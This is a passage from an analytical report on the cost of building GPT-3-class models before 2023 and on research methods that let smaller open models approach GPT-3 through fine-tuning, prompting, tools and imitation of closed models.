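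Both explanations have some support. EleutherAI wanted researchers to use the model, and GPT-NeoX-20B runs on two high-end gaming cards, while few academics could have run a model with 175 billion parameters. But people who could not finish a project have a reason to say afterwards that they did not want to, so I give more weight to the shortage of compute. EleutherAI could have trained a full-sized model only if CoreWeave had lent it the cards used to train GPT-NeoX-20B for most of a year, or several times as many for a shorter period.

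### OPT-175B

Meta was behind OpenAI in language models but was one of the richest technology companies in the world, so OPT-175B is weak evidence of what a poorer actor could have done. The project is more useful as a record of the work involved, because Meta published the team's logbook and code.

Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from start to trained model. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines, in a cluster that used 124 at a time. After each failure, they found and removed the faulty machines, then resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

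Training was also unstable. The model's error sometimes shot up, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. They abandoned their first settings early on and moved closer to those that OpenAI and Nvidia had published. Very little of this required new science, but it did require people who could tell hardware faults from bad settings while the cluster stood idle.

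Meta also benefited from other companies' openness. Its code drew on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for splitting a model across many GPUs, which EleutherAI, AI21 and BigScience also used. Cottier estimates that gaps in such software delayed Meta by only two weeks, a quarter of his estimate for EleutherAI.

### BLOOM

BLOOM is the best example of a large model from outside the major AI developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started BigScience, the project that built it, and more than 1,000 researchers took part. French research agencies contributed computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience trained the model there on 384 A100 GPUs between March and July 2022.

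Building a model like BLOOM takes fewer people than took part in the project. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who seems to have contributed the most to BLOOM's development, told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on the model's design and probably three on the engineering. Most of the other researchers worked on areas like data, evaluation and licensing.

BLOOM did worse than OPT-175B in the English tests of the previous section, probably in large part because of its training data. BigScience wanted a multilingual model, so it trained BLOOM on 46 languages and 13 programming languages. English made up 30% of the data, compared with 93% for GPT-3, so BLOOM saw about 110 billion tokens of English and GPT-3 about 280 billion. The gap with OPT-175B also depends on the choice of tests. On a small set of tasks that BigScience ran on both models, Cottier found the same average accuracy, about 47%.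 Since BigScience was not trying to build the best English model, BLOOM's English scores are weak evidence that a publicly funded project could not have matched GPT-3.

### Why the cost fell

Most of the drop from $12 million to $1.7 million came from better hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 cards. The A100 has two and a half times the V100's top speed, and the version Meta used has more than twice the memory, so a model fits onto fewer cards. Cottier estimates that the A100 can be up to six times more efficient, at a similar rental price.

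The second saving came from DeepMind, which showed in March 2022 that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla was clearly better. From many smaller runs, DeepMind's researchers derived a formula for a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next token:

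L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The first term is error that no model can remove. The second is error from the model's limited size, which comes to 0.06 for GPT-3, and the third is error from limited data, which comes to 0.25. GPT-3 was limited much more by its data than by its size, so making it larger would hardly have helped.

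Cottier used the formula to find the cheapest model that would match GPT-3's loss of about 2.00. The result was a model with 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3 took. He estimates that the final run would have cost about $290,000 on a developer's own hardware ($120,000–780,000) or $960,000 on cards rented without a discount ($380,000–2.6 million). He spent less time on these figures than on his other cost estimates.

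LLaMA-13B is close to this recipe, and Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Models with the same loss can still perform differently on a given task.

In September 2022 the American start-up MosaicML advertised GPT-3 quality for less than $500,000. It quoted about $450,000 for a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for that model, almost the same as GPT-3's, so the claim was reasonable in theory. But MosaicML was selling training services, and it had not yet released a model of that size.

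At these prices, far more organisations could afford to try. Cottier expected about 20 more actors to develop GPT-3-like models by August 2024, after reducing an initial guess of 100 to allow for the shortage of talent. EleutherAI's 96 cards could have completed the 10²³ operations in about 15 weeks. The barrier was therefore much higher in 2020 and 2021 than at the end of 2022. LLaMA came out only five months after MosaicML's offer, so it is unclear how many groups would otherwise have taken it up.

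### Running a model of that size

Once OPT-175B and BLOOM were available, people could get a model about as good as GPT-3 without paying to train one, but they still had to pay to run it. The Next Web estimated that a machine with 16 V100 cards, which could hold OPT-175B, would cost about $400,000, though most users would have rented instead.

Cottier estimates that BLOOM could generate 150 million English words in a day on one rented machine with eight A100 GPUs, for $240. The same amount of text from OpenAI's API cost $4,000 after the September 2022 price cut and $12,000 before.

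This comparison understates the cost of running BLOOM. The $240 assumes a rate of $10 an hour, which required a three-month contract costing about $22,000. Cottier also calculated the machine's speed from typical efficiency figures, but Liang and colleagues recorded only about a sixth of that speed for OPT-175B. At the lower speed, 150 million words would cost around $1,400, and the machine would have to be busy for about a third of the day before it became cheaper than OpenAI's API. A start-up with a few thousand customers might never have used it that much, but someone producing text in bulk could have saved a lot of money.

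People disagree about how much skill this took. Cottier thought a top 1% computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing would need up to three months to get BLOOM running. He guessed that about 5,000 people worldwide could do it, with an interval from 100 to 45,000. One reader replied that they had run Galactica, a Meta model with 120 billion parameters, in about five hours for $10, using Hugging Face's software. Running a model once is easier than serving customers with it, but the reply suggests that Cottier overestimated the difficulty. People without a large machine could also use Petals, a BigScience project that spreads BLOOM across volunteers' computers and produces about one token per second.

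Cottier at first estimated that even the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost only about 20% as much as developing it. He withdrew this estimate in February 2023, after finding better evidence that running the most successful models takes far more compute than training them. The correction matters little for a small user of BLOOM, but it means that a company hoping to compete with OpenAI would have had to spend heavily on running its model as well as training it.

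### Could not, or had no reason to

Some groups could not have trained a model comparable to GPT-3 before 2022. EleutherAI and the academics in BigScience wanted an open model enough to give their time to it, but their sponsors' hardware limited what they could train.

Among companies, a lack of motive better explains why so few replicated GPT-3. Cottier guesses that at least thousands of companies, and most states, could have afforded the compute, yet he found only about a dozen organisations or partnerships that developed a GPT-3-like model. Until September 2022, OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand tokens. At that price, the $6 million that Cottier estimates OPT-175B cost would have bought 100 billion tokens from GPT-3, or about 75 billion words. Few start-ups could expect to sell that much text, so renting GPT-3 made sense for nearly all of them unless OpenAI refused their application.

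Cottier points out that nobody can observe decisions not to train a model, so how much weight to give each of the two explanations is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's API weakened the case for training a competitor, but the demonstrations people built with it also made GPT-3 famous. Cottier ranks that publicity as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models.

The companies that trained GPT-3-like models had little reason to release the weights. Cottier counts nine such models between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, from developers including Google, Baidu, the Korean company Naver and AI21, and none had widely available weights. Much of the 23-month wait for open weights therefore resulted from developers' decisions not to release them.

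Meta's release of OPT-175B shortened the wait for an open model of GPT-3's size only slightly, from about 26 months to 23. BigScience had started training BLOOM, which was funded largely by French research agencies, before Meta's announcement and released it to anyone who wanted it two months afterwards. Even BLOOM depended on what the leading companies chose to publish, because BigScience built it with free software from Nvidia and Microsoft and with the methods OpenAI had described in its paper.

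## Experiments that improved weak open models cheaply

A group that could not train a model as good as GPT-3 could still try to improve a smaller one. Between 2020 and early 2023, researchers published cheap ways to improve open models, and several reported that a model with a small fraction of GPT-3's parameters had matched or beaten it. Most of these claims are accurate as stated, but the researchers usually compared their model with GPT-3 as OpenAI launched it in 2020, using a plain few-shot prompt, and they mostly chose tasks with short answers that a program can mark.

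### Fine-tuning on a handful of examples

An early result appeared about three months after OpenAI opened its API. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, started from ALBERT, a Google model of the BERT type with only 223 million parameters. Such models learn by filling in missing words, so the two researchers turned every task into a sentence with a gap. To judge a restaurant review, for example, they would add "It was ___" and compare how well "great" and "terrible" fit. If s(y) is the model's raw score for the word that stands for answer y, the probability of that answer is

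P(y) = exp s(y) ÷ Σ exp s(y′)

where the sum runs over all the allowed answers. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the correct answer on 32 labelled examples.

Some prompt wordings work better than others, but 32 examples are too few to tell which. Schick and Schütze therefore fine-tuned several copies of ALBERT on different wordings, used them together to label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and trained a final model on those labels. They called this pattern-exploiting training, or PET. An extended version, iPET, repeats the labelling over several rounds.

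On the SuperGLUE reading and inference tests, iPET averaged 75.4 and PET 74.0, while GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples in its prompt. Training took several hours on one GPU. A version of GPT-3 close in size to ALBERT, the model PET used, scored 18 points lower than PET, so the method made up for a very large difference in scale. A T5 fine-tuned on the full training sets still scored about 14 points higher than iPET, so the method did not replace labelled data. GPT-3 and both versions of PET did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

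In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) used no unlabelled examples and used T5 to generate the prompt wordings. They tested their method, LM-BFF, on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class. On film reviews it scored 93.0%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and 95.0% for fine-tuning on the whole dataset. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 77.5%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 92.6% with the full data.

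Ordinary fine-tuning had caught up on the harder task by about 256 examples per class, so a company with a few hundred labelled examples had little need for LM-BFF. The paper is also weaker evidence about GPT-3 than it may seem, because its "GPT-3" baseline uses GPT-3's prompting method on RoBERTa, not GPT-3 itself.

### Training on many tasks at once

Instruction tuning trains a model on labelled examples from many tasks so that it can attempt a new one from a description alone. BigScience tried this on T5 before it trained BLOOM. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked researchers to write prompts for existing labelled datasets, and 36 people contributed. The collection had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper was written. The team fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on part of it, leaving out four kinds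 of task, and called the result T0.

Without worked examples, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from the four kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. The exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, in which the model has to complete a sentence or passage. T0's HellaSwag score rose from 34% to 58% when the team removed the instructions from the prompt, but was still below GPT-3's.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had just reported, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), that instruction tuning made models with 68 and 137 billion parameters better at unfamiliar tasks but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggested that the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Webson and colleagues saw gains even at 3 billion parameters. They thought that either their more varied prompts or T5's original training, in which it filled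 in missing stretches of text, might explain the difference.

Google's own Flan-T5 was later evidence against the capacity explanation. In October 2022 the company released versions of T5 that it had tuned on about 1,800 tasks. Tuning the largest took well under 1% of the compute used in its original training, and raised its MMLU score from chance to nearly the level of text-davinci-002. Part of that gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which were common in the tuning tasks. Still, a score that high must also reflect knowledge that was already in T5 but did not show in its answers.

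T-Few combined instruction tuning with a few examples of the task at hand. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, left T0's own weights unchanged and trained a small add-on for each task. At certain points inside the network, the add-on multiplies each number in the model's internal signal x by a learned factor:

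x → l ⊙ x

Here l is the list of factors, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. All the factors for one task fit in a 4.2 MB file. Training them took half an hour on one A100 and cost about $2.

The results on T0's unfamiliar tasks show how much each step contributed:

| Model | Examples of the task | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5, adapted to continue text | in the prompt | 49.6 |
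| T0 | none | 66.9 |
| T-Few | used for fine-tuning | 72.4 |
| GPT-3 | in the prompt | 66.6 |

Instruction tuning alone brought T5 level with few-shot GPT-3, and the $2 of extra training put it almost 6 points ahead. GPT-3 also needed about a thousand times as many operations as T-Few to answer each question, because it had to reprocess a median of 41 worked examples every time. Storing the processed examples would have removed most of that extra computation, but GPT-3 would still have needed many times more than T-Few.

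Liu and colleagues then applied the recipe unchanged to RAFT, with 50 labelled examples for each of its 11 classification tasks. T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the human baseline and 62.7% for GPT-3. HELM's RAFT scores came from a different set-up, so they are not comparable with these.

### Ask Me Anything

In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompts, so their method needed neither training nor a labelled dataset. They observed that GPT-J-6B often failed because of how people prompted it. In a sample of the model's training text, ordinary questions were about a thousand times as common as instructions to answer "true or false". On one small inference test, GPT-J-6B scored 22% when asked for an answer of that kind and 83% when asked an ordinary question.

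One of their examples has a passage that reads "John invited Mark to watch Jurassic Park with his family at the theater". The task is to decide whether the claim "John went to the park" is true. The method has three steps:

1. The model rewrites the claim as a question. Its prompt contains a few models to copy, such as turning "Jack camped with Mark" into "Did Jack camp with Mark?". One prompt produces "Did John go to the park?", and another, with different examples, produces "Where did John go?".
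2. The model answers each question in a separate prompt that includes the passage. It might reply "No" to one question and "the theater" to the other. Both answers count as votes against the claim.
3. A separate program combines the votes. Each pair of prompts, one to write the question and one to answer it, is a prompt chain, and Arora and colleagues used three to six chains per task. If a third chain wrongly answered "Yes", a simple majority would still reject the claim.

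A simple majority gives a poor chain as much influence as a good one. Arora and colleagues instead estimated how reliable each chain was, without using any correct answers. In simplified form, suppose that two chains answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probabilities a and b, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With three chains, a program can measure how often each pair agrees on unlabelled questions, then use those three rates to solve for each chain's accuracy, assuming the chains do better than chance. It weights each chain's vote by log(a ÷ (1 − a)), where a is the chain's accuracy. A chain that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and two chains that are right 60% of the time get 0.4 each, so the most accurate chain outvotes the other two. Real chains often make the same mistakes, so the full method also estimates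 which chains' errors are related.

With this method, GPT-J-6B matched or beat few-shot GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks. The table averages the published scores by type of task. The plain GPT-J-6B prompts had three worked examples, and GPT-3's usually had many more.

| Type of task (number of tests) | GPT-J-6B, plain prompt | GPT-J-6B, Ask Me Anything | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts by topic or sentiment (4) | 63 | 84 | 75 |
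| Whether one text follows from another (5) | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| Word meanings and pronouns (2) | 45 | 69 | 65 |
| Likely causes and story endings (2) | 64 | 86 | 90 |
| Questions about a supplied passage (4) | 59 | 64 | 69 |
| Factual questions with no passage (3) | 26 | 33 | 36 |
| All 20 | 48 | 64 | 63 |

The gain of more than 15 points over a plain prompt is impressive, but GPT-J-6B beat GPT-3 only narrowly. Six of its 15 wins were by a point or less, while all five losses were by at least 8 points. Its higher average also depends on a single test, sorting Amazon reviews by product type, where GPT-3 did unusually badly. Without that test, GPT-3's average is slightly higher.

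Arora and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the text contains everything needed for the answer, and least when the model has to remember facts. This is broadly right for inference and pronouns, but it fits less well for reading comprehension, their own example. Most of the gain there came from DROP, a test that often involves counting or simple sums. On the other three reading tests the average gain was under 1 point, and GPT-3 stayed at least 10 points ahead. Results on the factual tests also varied. GPT-J-6B gained 15 points on a set of simple questions when the researchers had it write relevant background first. On NaturalQuestions it gained 6 points and still trailed GPT-3 by 10.

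The weighted voting made less difference than the rewording. It beat a simple majority by more than 2 points in only one of the 15 tests that compared the two, but without it GPT-J-6B would have matched or beaten GPT-3 on 13 benchmarks instead of 15. The choice of model mattered more. With the same method, the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM beat GPT-3 on only five of the 20 benchmarks.

Ask Me Anything needed no setup beyond writing the prompts, but it was slow. On two of the tests, GPT-J-6B took about 30 seconds of A100 time per question. That was fast enough to label about a thousand documents overnight, but not for a product whose users expected an immediate reply.

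### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, one of the most successful prompting methods of 2022, did little for small models. The worked examples in the prompt include the reasoning that leads to each answer, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Google researchers, who introduced the method in January 2022, found that it raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57%. But the gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and small models wrote fluent but incorrect reasoning.

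*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-J-6B solved 3.0% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 3.1% when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped more on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, where it raised the score from about 21%, roughly what guessing would score, to 37%.

Self-consistency, a later addition, has the model reason through the same question several times and takes the most common answer, which does not help much when most of the attempts are bad. Arora and colleagues tried it on GPT-J-6B with five attempts per question. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, it scored 47%, below both chance and the 59% the model got from a plain prompt. It also lost about 3 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage and gained only 1 point on a second inference test.

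Training a model on reasoning worked better than prompting it to reason. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) starts from questions with known answers but no written explanations. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes it, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then trains only on the attempts that reach the correct answer. The improved model then repeats the process. For questions the model gets wrong, STaR can also show it the answer and prompt it to write reasoning that leads there.

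After this training, GPT-J-6B scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. A GPT-3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the answers scored 73.0%. In a small trial with 50 questions, people tended to prefer the model's explanations to human-written ones.

The same method helped much less with mathematics. GPT-J-6B's score on GSM8K rose to 10.7%, about twice what ordinary fine-tuning achieved, but less than a third of text-davinci-002's 35%. STaR can train a model only on problems that the model sometimes solves or can explain once it has seen the answer, so a model that starts at 3% produces few good solutions to train on.

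### Retrieval and tools

Small models can store few facts because they have few parameters. Atlas, which Meta researchers published in August 2022, gets around this by searching a large collection of text. One part of the system finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and an 11-billion-parameter model based on T5 uses them to generate the answer. The researchers trained the two parts together, so the search got better at finding passages that helped the model answer.

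With 64 training examples, Atlas answered 42% of NaturalQuestions correctly. GPT-3 had scored 30% with 64 examples in its prompt, and PaLM, with about 50 times as many parameters as Atlas, scored just under 40%. Open models had trailed GPT-3 in factual recall from the start, and here a fairly small system overtook it. However, Atlas needs a collection of text that contains the answer, which its operator has to store and search.

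Toolformer, from February 2023, gave GPT-J-6B a calculator, a Wikipedia search, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Its first author was Schick, by then at Meta. His team had the model insert possible tool requests into ordinary text, ran them, and kept a request only if the result made the following words easier to predict:

loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

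Fine-tuning on the text that passed this filter taught the model when to use each tool. On ASDiv, a set of short arithmetic word problems, GPT-J-6B's score rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, while GPT-3 scored 14.0% without a calculator. Search helped less. On NaturalQuestions, Toolformer scored 18% and GPT-3 scored 23% when neither was given worked examples. Toolformer also could not feed the result of one tool into another, so it was of limited use on problems with several steps.

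### How fair the comparisons with GPT-3 were

Hardly any of these experiments gave GPT-3 the same help as the smaller model. Toolformer compared a model with a calculator to one without, and GPT-3 with access to Wikipedia would surely have answered more factual questions too.

There is some evidence of how a larger model would have done with Ask Me Anything. Arora and colleagues also tested the method on OPT and BLOOM at sizes up to 176 billion parameters, and the gain in points rose with size before levelling off. The average gain across all the models was about 10 points. Even half that gain would have put GPT-3 clearly ahead of GPT-J-6B again. GPT-3 might have gained less than OPT-175B, though, since the published results suggest that the full-sized GPT-3 did much better on awkward true-or-false prompts than its smaller versions did.

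STaR is the main exception because it compared GPT-J-6B with a GPT-3 that had also been fine-tuned. The two models nearly tied, although GPT-3 had trained only on answers and GPT-J-6B had also trained on its own reasoning. API customers could fine-tune GPT-3 this way from 2021, so it was a realistic alternative to building on GPT-J-6B.

The version of GPT-3 in these comparisons was also increasingly out of date. Ask Me Anything appeared in October 2022, months after OpenAI began selling text-davinci-002. Other researchers had already published the newer model's score on one benchmark of questions about recent news. Arora and colleagues reran the test on the original Davinci for consistency with their other comparisons, and GPT-J-6B beat it by 0.6 points.

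OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 were sometimes better than a typical user could get. When Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 OpenAI's own prompt for RTE through the API, it scored 58.8% instead of the published 63.5%. Nine other reasonable prompts gave results close to guessing. A small model that worked reliably with most wordings could therefore have been more useful than its published lead over GPT-3 suggests.

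Several of the methods also needed more data than "few-shot" implies. PET used thousands of unlabelled examples from the same task. T-Few needed only a few dozen labelled examples per task, but it started from T0, which had already been trained on dozens of labelled datasets. STaR used thousands of questions with known answers. Much of this data was free to download, but a company with an unusual task would have had to collect its own.

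Trailing actors could have done some of this work themselves, and in several cases they did. PET came from the University of Munich, LM-BFF from Princeton and MIT, and T-Few from the University of North Carolina. Stanford researchers led the work on Ask Me Anything, using computing time from a start-up. But Flan-T5, Atlas and Toolformer came from Google and Meta. T0 came from a collaboration that trained it with computing credits donated by Google.

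The university groups also depended on large companies for most of their main base models. ALBERT and T5 came from Google and RoBERTa from Meta, and only GPT-J-6B came from outside the large companies. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what people can do cheaply with a decent base model, but they give little evidence of how people would manage without one.

### Which tasks gained

Cheap enhancements worked best for sorting and judging short texts. T-Few beat GPT-3 by 13 points on RAFT, a gap that a better prompt can't easily explain, and RAFT's tasks resemble work that companies pay for. Open models were already strong at such tasks, so the enhancements mostly made a good option cheaper and let it work with fewer labelled examples.

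The method made a large difference for questions about a supplied text. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test of this kind, GPT-J-6B with Ask Me Anything scored about 10 points below GPT-3, while iPET, with a model less than a twentieth of GPT-J-6B's size, scored about 5 points above GPT-3. A developer with a few labelled examples and access to the weights could therefore do better than one who relied on prompts alone.

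Weak models got much better at factual questions and simple arithmetic when given the right tool, but better prompts helped much less. A program can look up or calculate the answers to these questions. Problems that require several steps of reasoning lack such a clear external source, and weak models stayed far behind larger ones on them. Chain-of-thought prompting widened the gap, because it helped the largest models and did almost nothing for GPT-J-6B.

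These experiments provide little evidence about drafting or conversation. Liu and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice tasks, and left summarisation for later work. When Arora and colleagues tested small models on writing questions and listing possible answers, the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 did poorly. Training on short answers to benchmark questions had made T5 much better at benchmarks, but the resulting model would have been of little use to a start-up that wanted to sell marketing copy.

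## Experiments that changed the base model or copied a closed one

Most of the experiments in the previous section kept one base model and changed the method, so they can't show how much of a result came from the base. Two other kinds of study give better evidence of this. In some, researchers gave several base models the same further training. In others, they trained an open model on text written by a strong closed model, to see whether this could make up for a weak base. Both kinds also tested drafting and conversation, which the earlier experiments barely covered.

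### Imitation before LLaMA

In *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues used GPT-3 to write its own instruction-tuning data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks from a growing pool and asked for more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. A program discarded obviously broken examples and any task whose wording was too close to an existing one. This produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

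Self-Instruct tested its tuned GPT-3 on 119 unfamiliar tasks using ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before the tuning and 39.9 after it, while OpenAI's own instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8. The 33-point gain exaggerates how much GPT-3 had learned, because the original model scored far below even an untuned T5 (25.7), largely because it rambled and failed to stop after answering.

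A second test used 252 new requests of the kind customers might make, such as writing emails. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The tuned GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer only 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001, even though just 54% of a sample of 200 training examples were correct in every respect. When the researchers had the newer text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers in the training data, the share of acceptable responses rose by 10 points.

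Generating the Self-Instruct data cost about $600 and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost $338, so an API customer could have afforded both. The improved model still ran on OpenAI's servers, however. Because GPT-3 both generated the data and was fine-tuned on it, Self-Instruct shows that a strong base model could be made to follow instructions cheaply, but not whether a weak one would have benefited as much.

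Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, tried a similar method on an open model. They started from 15 examples, had text-davinci-002 write about 68,000 new ones, and expanded these to 240,000 by rewording the instructions. They then fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on this data. The table compares it with the same T5 trained on 64,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a human-written collection.

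| Test | T5 before tuning | Human-written data | Generated data (64,000 examples) | Generated data with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions, new tasks | 24.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0's unfamiliar tasks | 40.2 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original wording | 0.0 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, as questions | 0.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry, basic language tasks | 20.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

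Models trained on the generated data did about as well as those trained on human-written data, or better, except on new tasks from the human-written collection. Honovich and colleagues estimated that each generated example cost 2 cents before rewording, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one. At those prices, 64,000 examples would cost about $1,300 instead of at least $32,000. Google's Flan-T5, trained on about 14 million examples, still did better on both versions of BIG-bench Hard.

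The choice of teacher mattered a lot. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 examples, T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, and 44.2 when the original GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers. When GPT-3 wrote the answers too, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3 often started with the right answer and then kept writing. Self-Instruct had avoided some of this by showing GPT-3 complete examples and cutting off its output at the start of the next task. So the original GPT-3 could work as a teacher with precautions like these, but copying became much easier once OpenAI sold a model that followed instructions.

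Copying one skill at a time had worked before then. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write everyday statements about causes and effects, and filtered them with a small classifier trained on human judgements. They then trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the statements that passed. Human raters accepted about 88% of the trained GPT-2's statements and 73% of GPT-3's. GPT-2 could do better because the filter had removed many of GPT-3's mistakes from its training data.

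Reasoning was harder to copy. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues at Google trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on solutions written by PaLM, which raised its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 8% to 22%. That was about twice what GPT-J-6B had reached by training on its own reasoning, but well below text-davinci-002. Outsiders could not have repeated the experiment because they had no access to PaLM.

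### The same data on four base models

The clearest evidence on the base model's contribution came from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned four open base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of seven datasets. People wrote four of the datasets, and the other three included answers from OpenAI's models, some of them in ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

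OPT and Pythia represent the models available before LLaMA. EleutherAI published Pythia only in early 2023, but trained it on slightly less text than GPT-J-6B, drawn from the same collection. The table gives each base model's scores after tuning and the amount of training text that Wang and colleagues list for it.

| Test | OPT (180 billion tokens) | Pythia (300 billion) | LLaMA (1 trillion) | LLaMA 2 (2 trillion) |
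|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 32.6 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.5 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, reasoning | 27.9 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| TyDi QA, questions in 11 languages | 24.1 | 32.8 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval, programming, ten attempts | 8.9 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| Open-ended requests, wins over text-davinci-003 | 25.9 | 23.5 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
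| Average | 22.2 | 26.2 | 38.3 | 45.7 |

LLaMA beat both older models on every test, and LLaMA 2 beat LLaMA. The largest difference between Pythia and LLaMA was on open-ended requests, where LLaMA's win rate was double Pythia's. Of the six tests, that one is the closest to drafting and conversation.

LLaMA was trained on more than three times as much text as Pythia, and LLaMA 2 on twice as much as LLaMA. Wang and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the ranking. But the developers also chose different text and made different design decisions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the amount. Pythia did more than twice as well as OPT at programming, even though the two models processed roughly the same number of tokens, because Meta went through part of OPT's 180 billion more than once. EleutherAI's training data for Pythia contained a good deal of code.

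Wang and colleagues also tested the LLaMA models before instruction tuning, so the effect of a better base can be compared with the effect of tuning. On the first five tests in the table, LLaMA averaged 26.7 before tuning and 36.2 after. Pythia averaged 26.7 after tuning, the same as LLaMA before it.

The benefits of tuning and of a better base model largely added up. Tuning raised LLaMA 2 from 34.2 to 43.4 on the same five tests, a gain of about 9 points, similar to LLaMA's. In mathematics, however, LLaMA 2 gained 25 points and LLaMA gained 15, although they had started only 2 points apart. Tuning helped much larger models less. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA gained under 2 points on average and got worse at BIG-bench Hard.

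The choice of data could matter as much as the choice of base model. When Wang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets, its average score across all six tests ranged from 20.9 to 45.2, almost the same range as in the table above. Data from GPT-3 became less useful as open base models improved. The Self-Instruct data, which the original GPT-3 wrote, was among the worst for LLaMA, lowering its MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4 and more than halving its programming score.

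On open-ended requests, a smaller, weaker base model could score higher than a larger, better one if it was trained on better data. OPT, with 7 billion parameters and the full mixture, won 25.9% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA won only 21.9% after training on the data that text-davinci-003 had written for Stanford's chatbot Alpaca. But GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and it seems to have favored long answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a typical answer. Alpaca's training answers averaged 65 tokens, while those from the shared ChatGPT conversations averaged 358. Longer answers may therefore explain some of OPT's lead.

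Part of OPT's result came from training on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which did not exist when Meta released OPT. A developer in the summer of 2022 could have trained OPT on text-davinci-002's answers but not on these, so 25.9% is probably more than a chatbot of that size could have reached before LLaMA. Larger open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-66B might have done better, but they cost more to run.

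### Copying ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, after Alpaca and its successor Vicuna, many people in the industry thought that copying could transfer nearly everything a closed model knew, so a weak base model would hardly matter. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers. The data came from about 50,000 shared conversations, 27,000 answers in a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public Discord servers. The largest training set had 150 million tokens.

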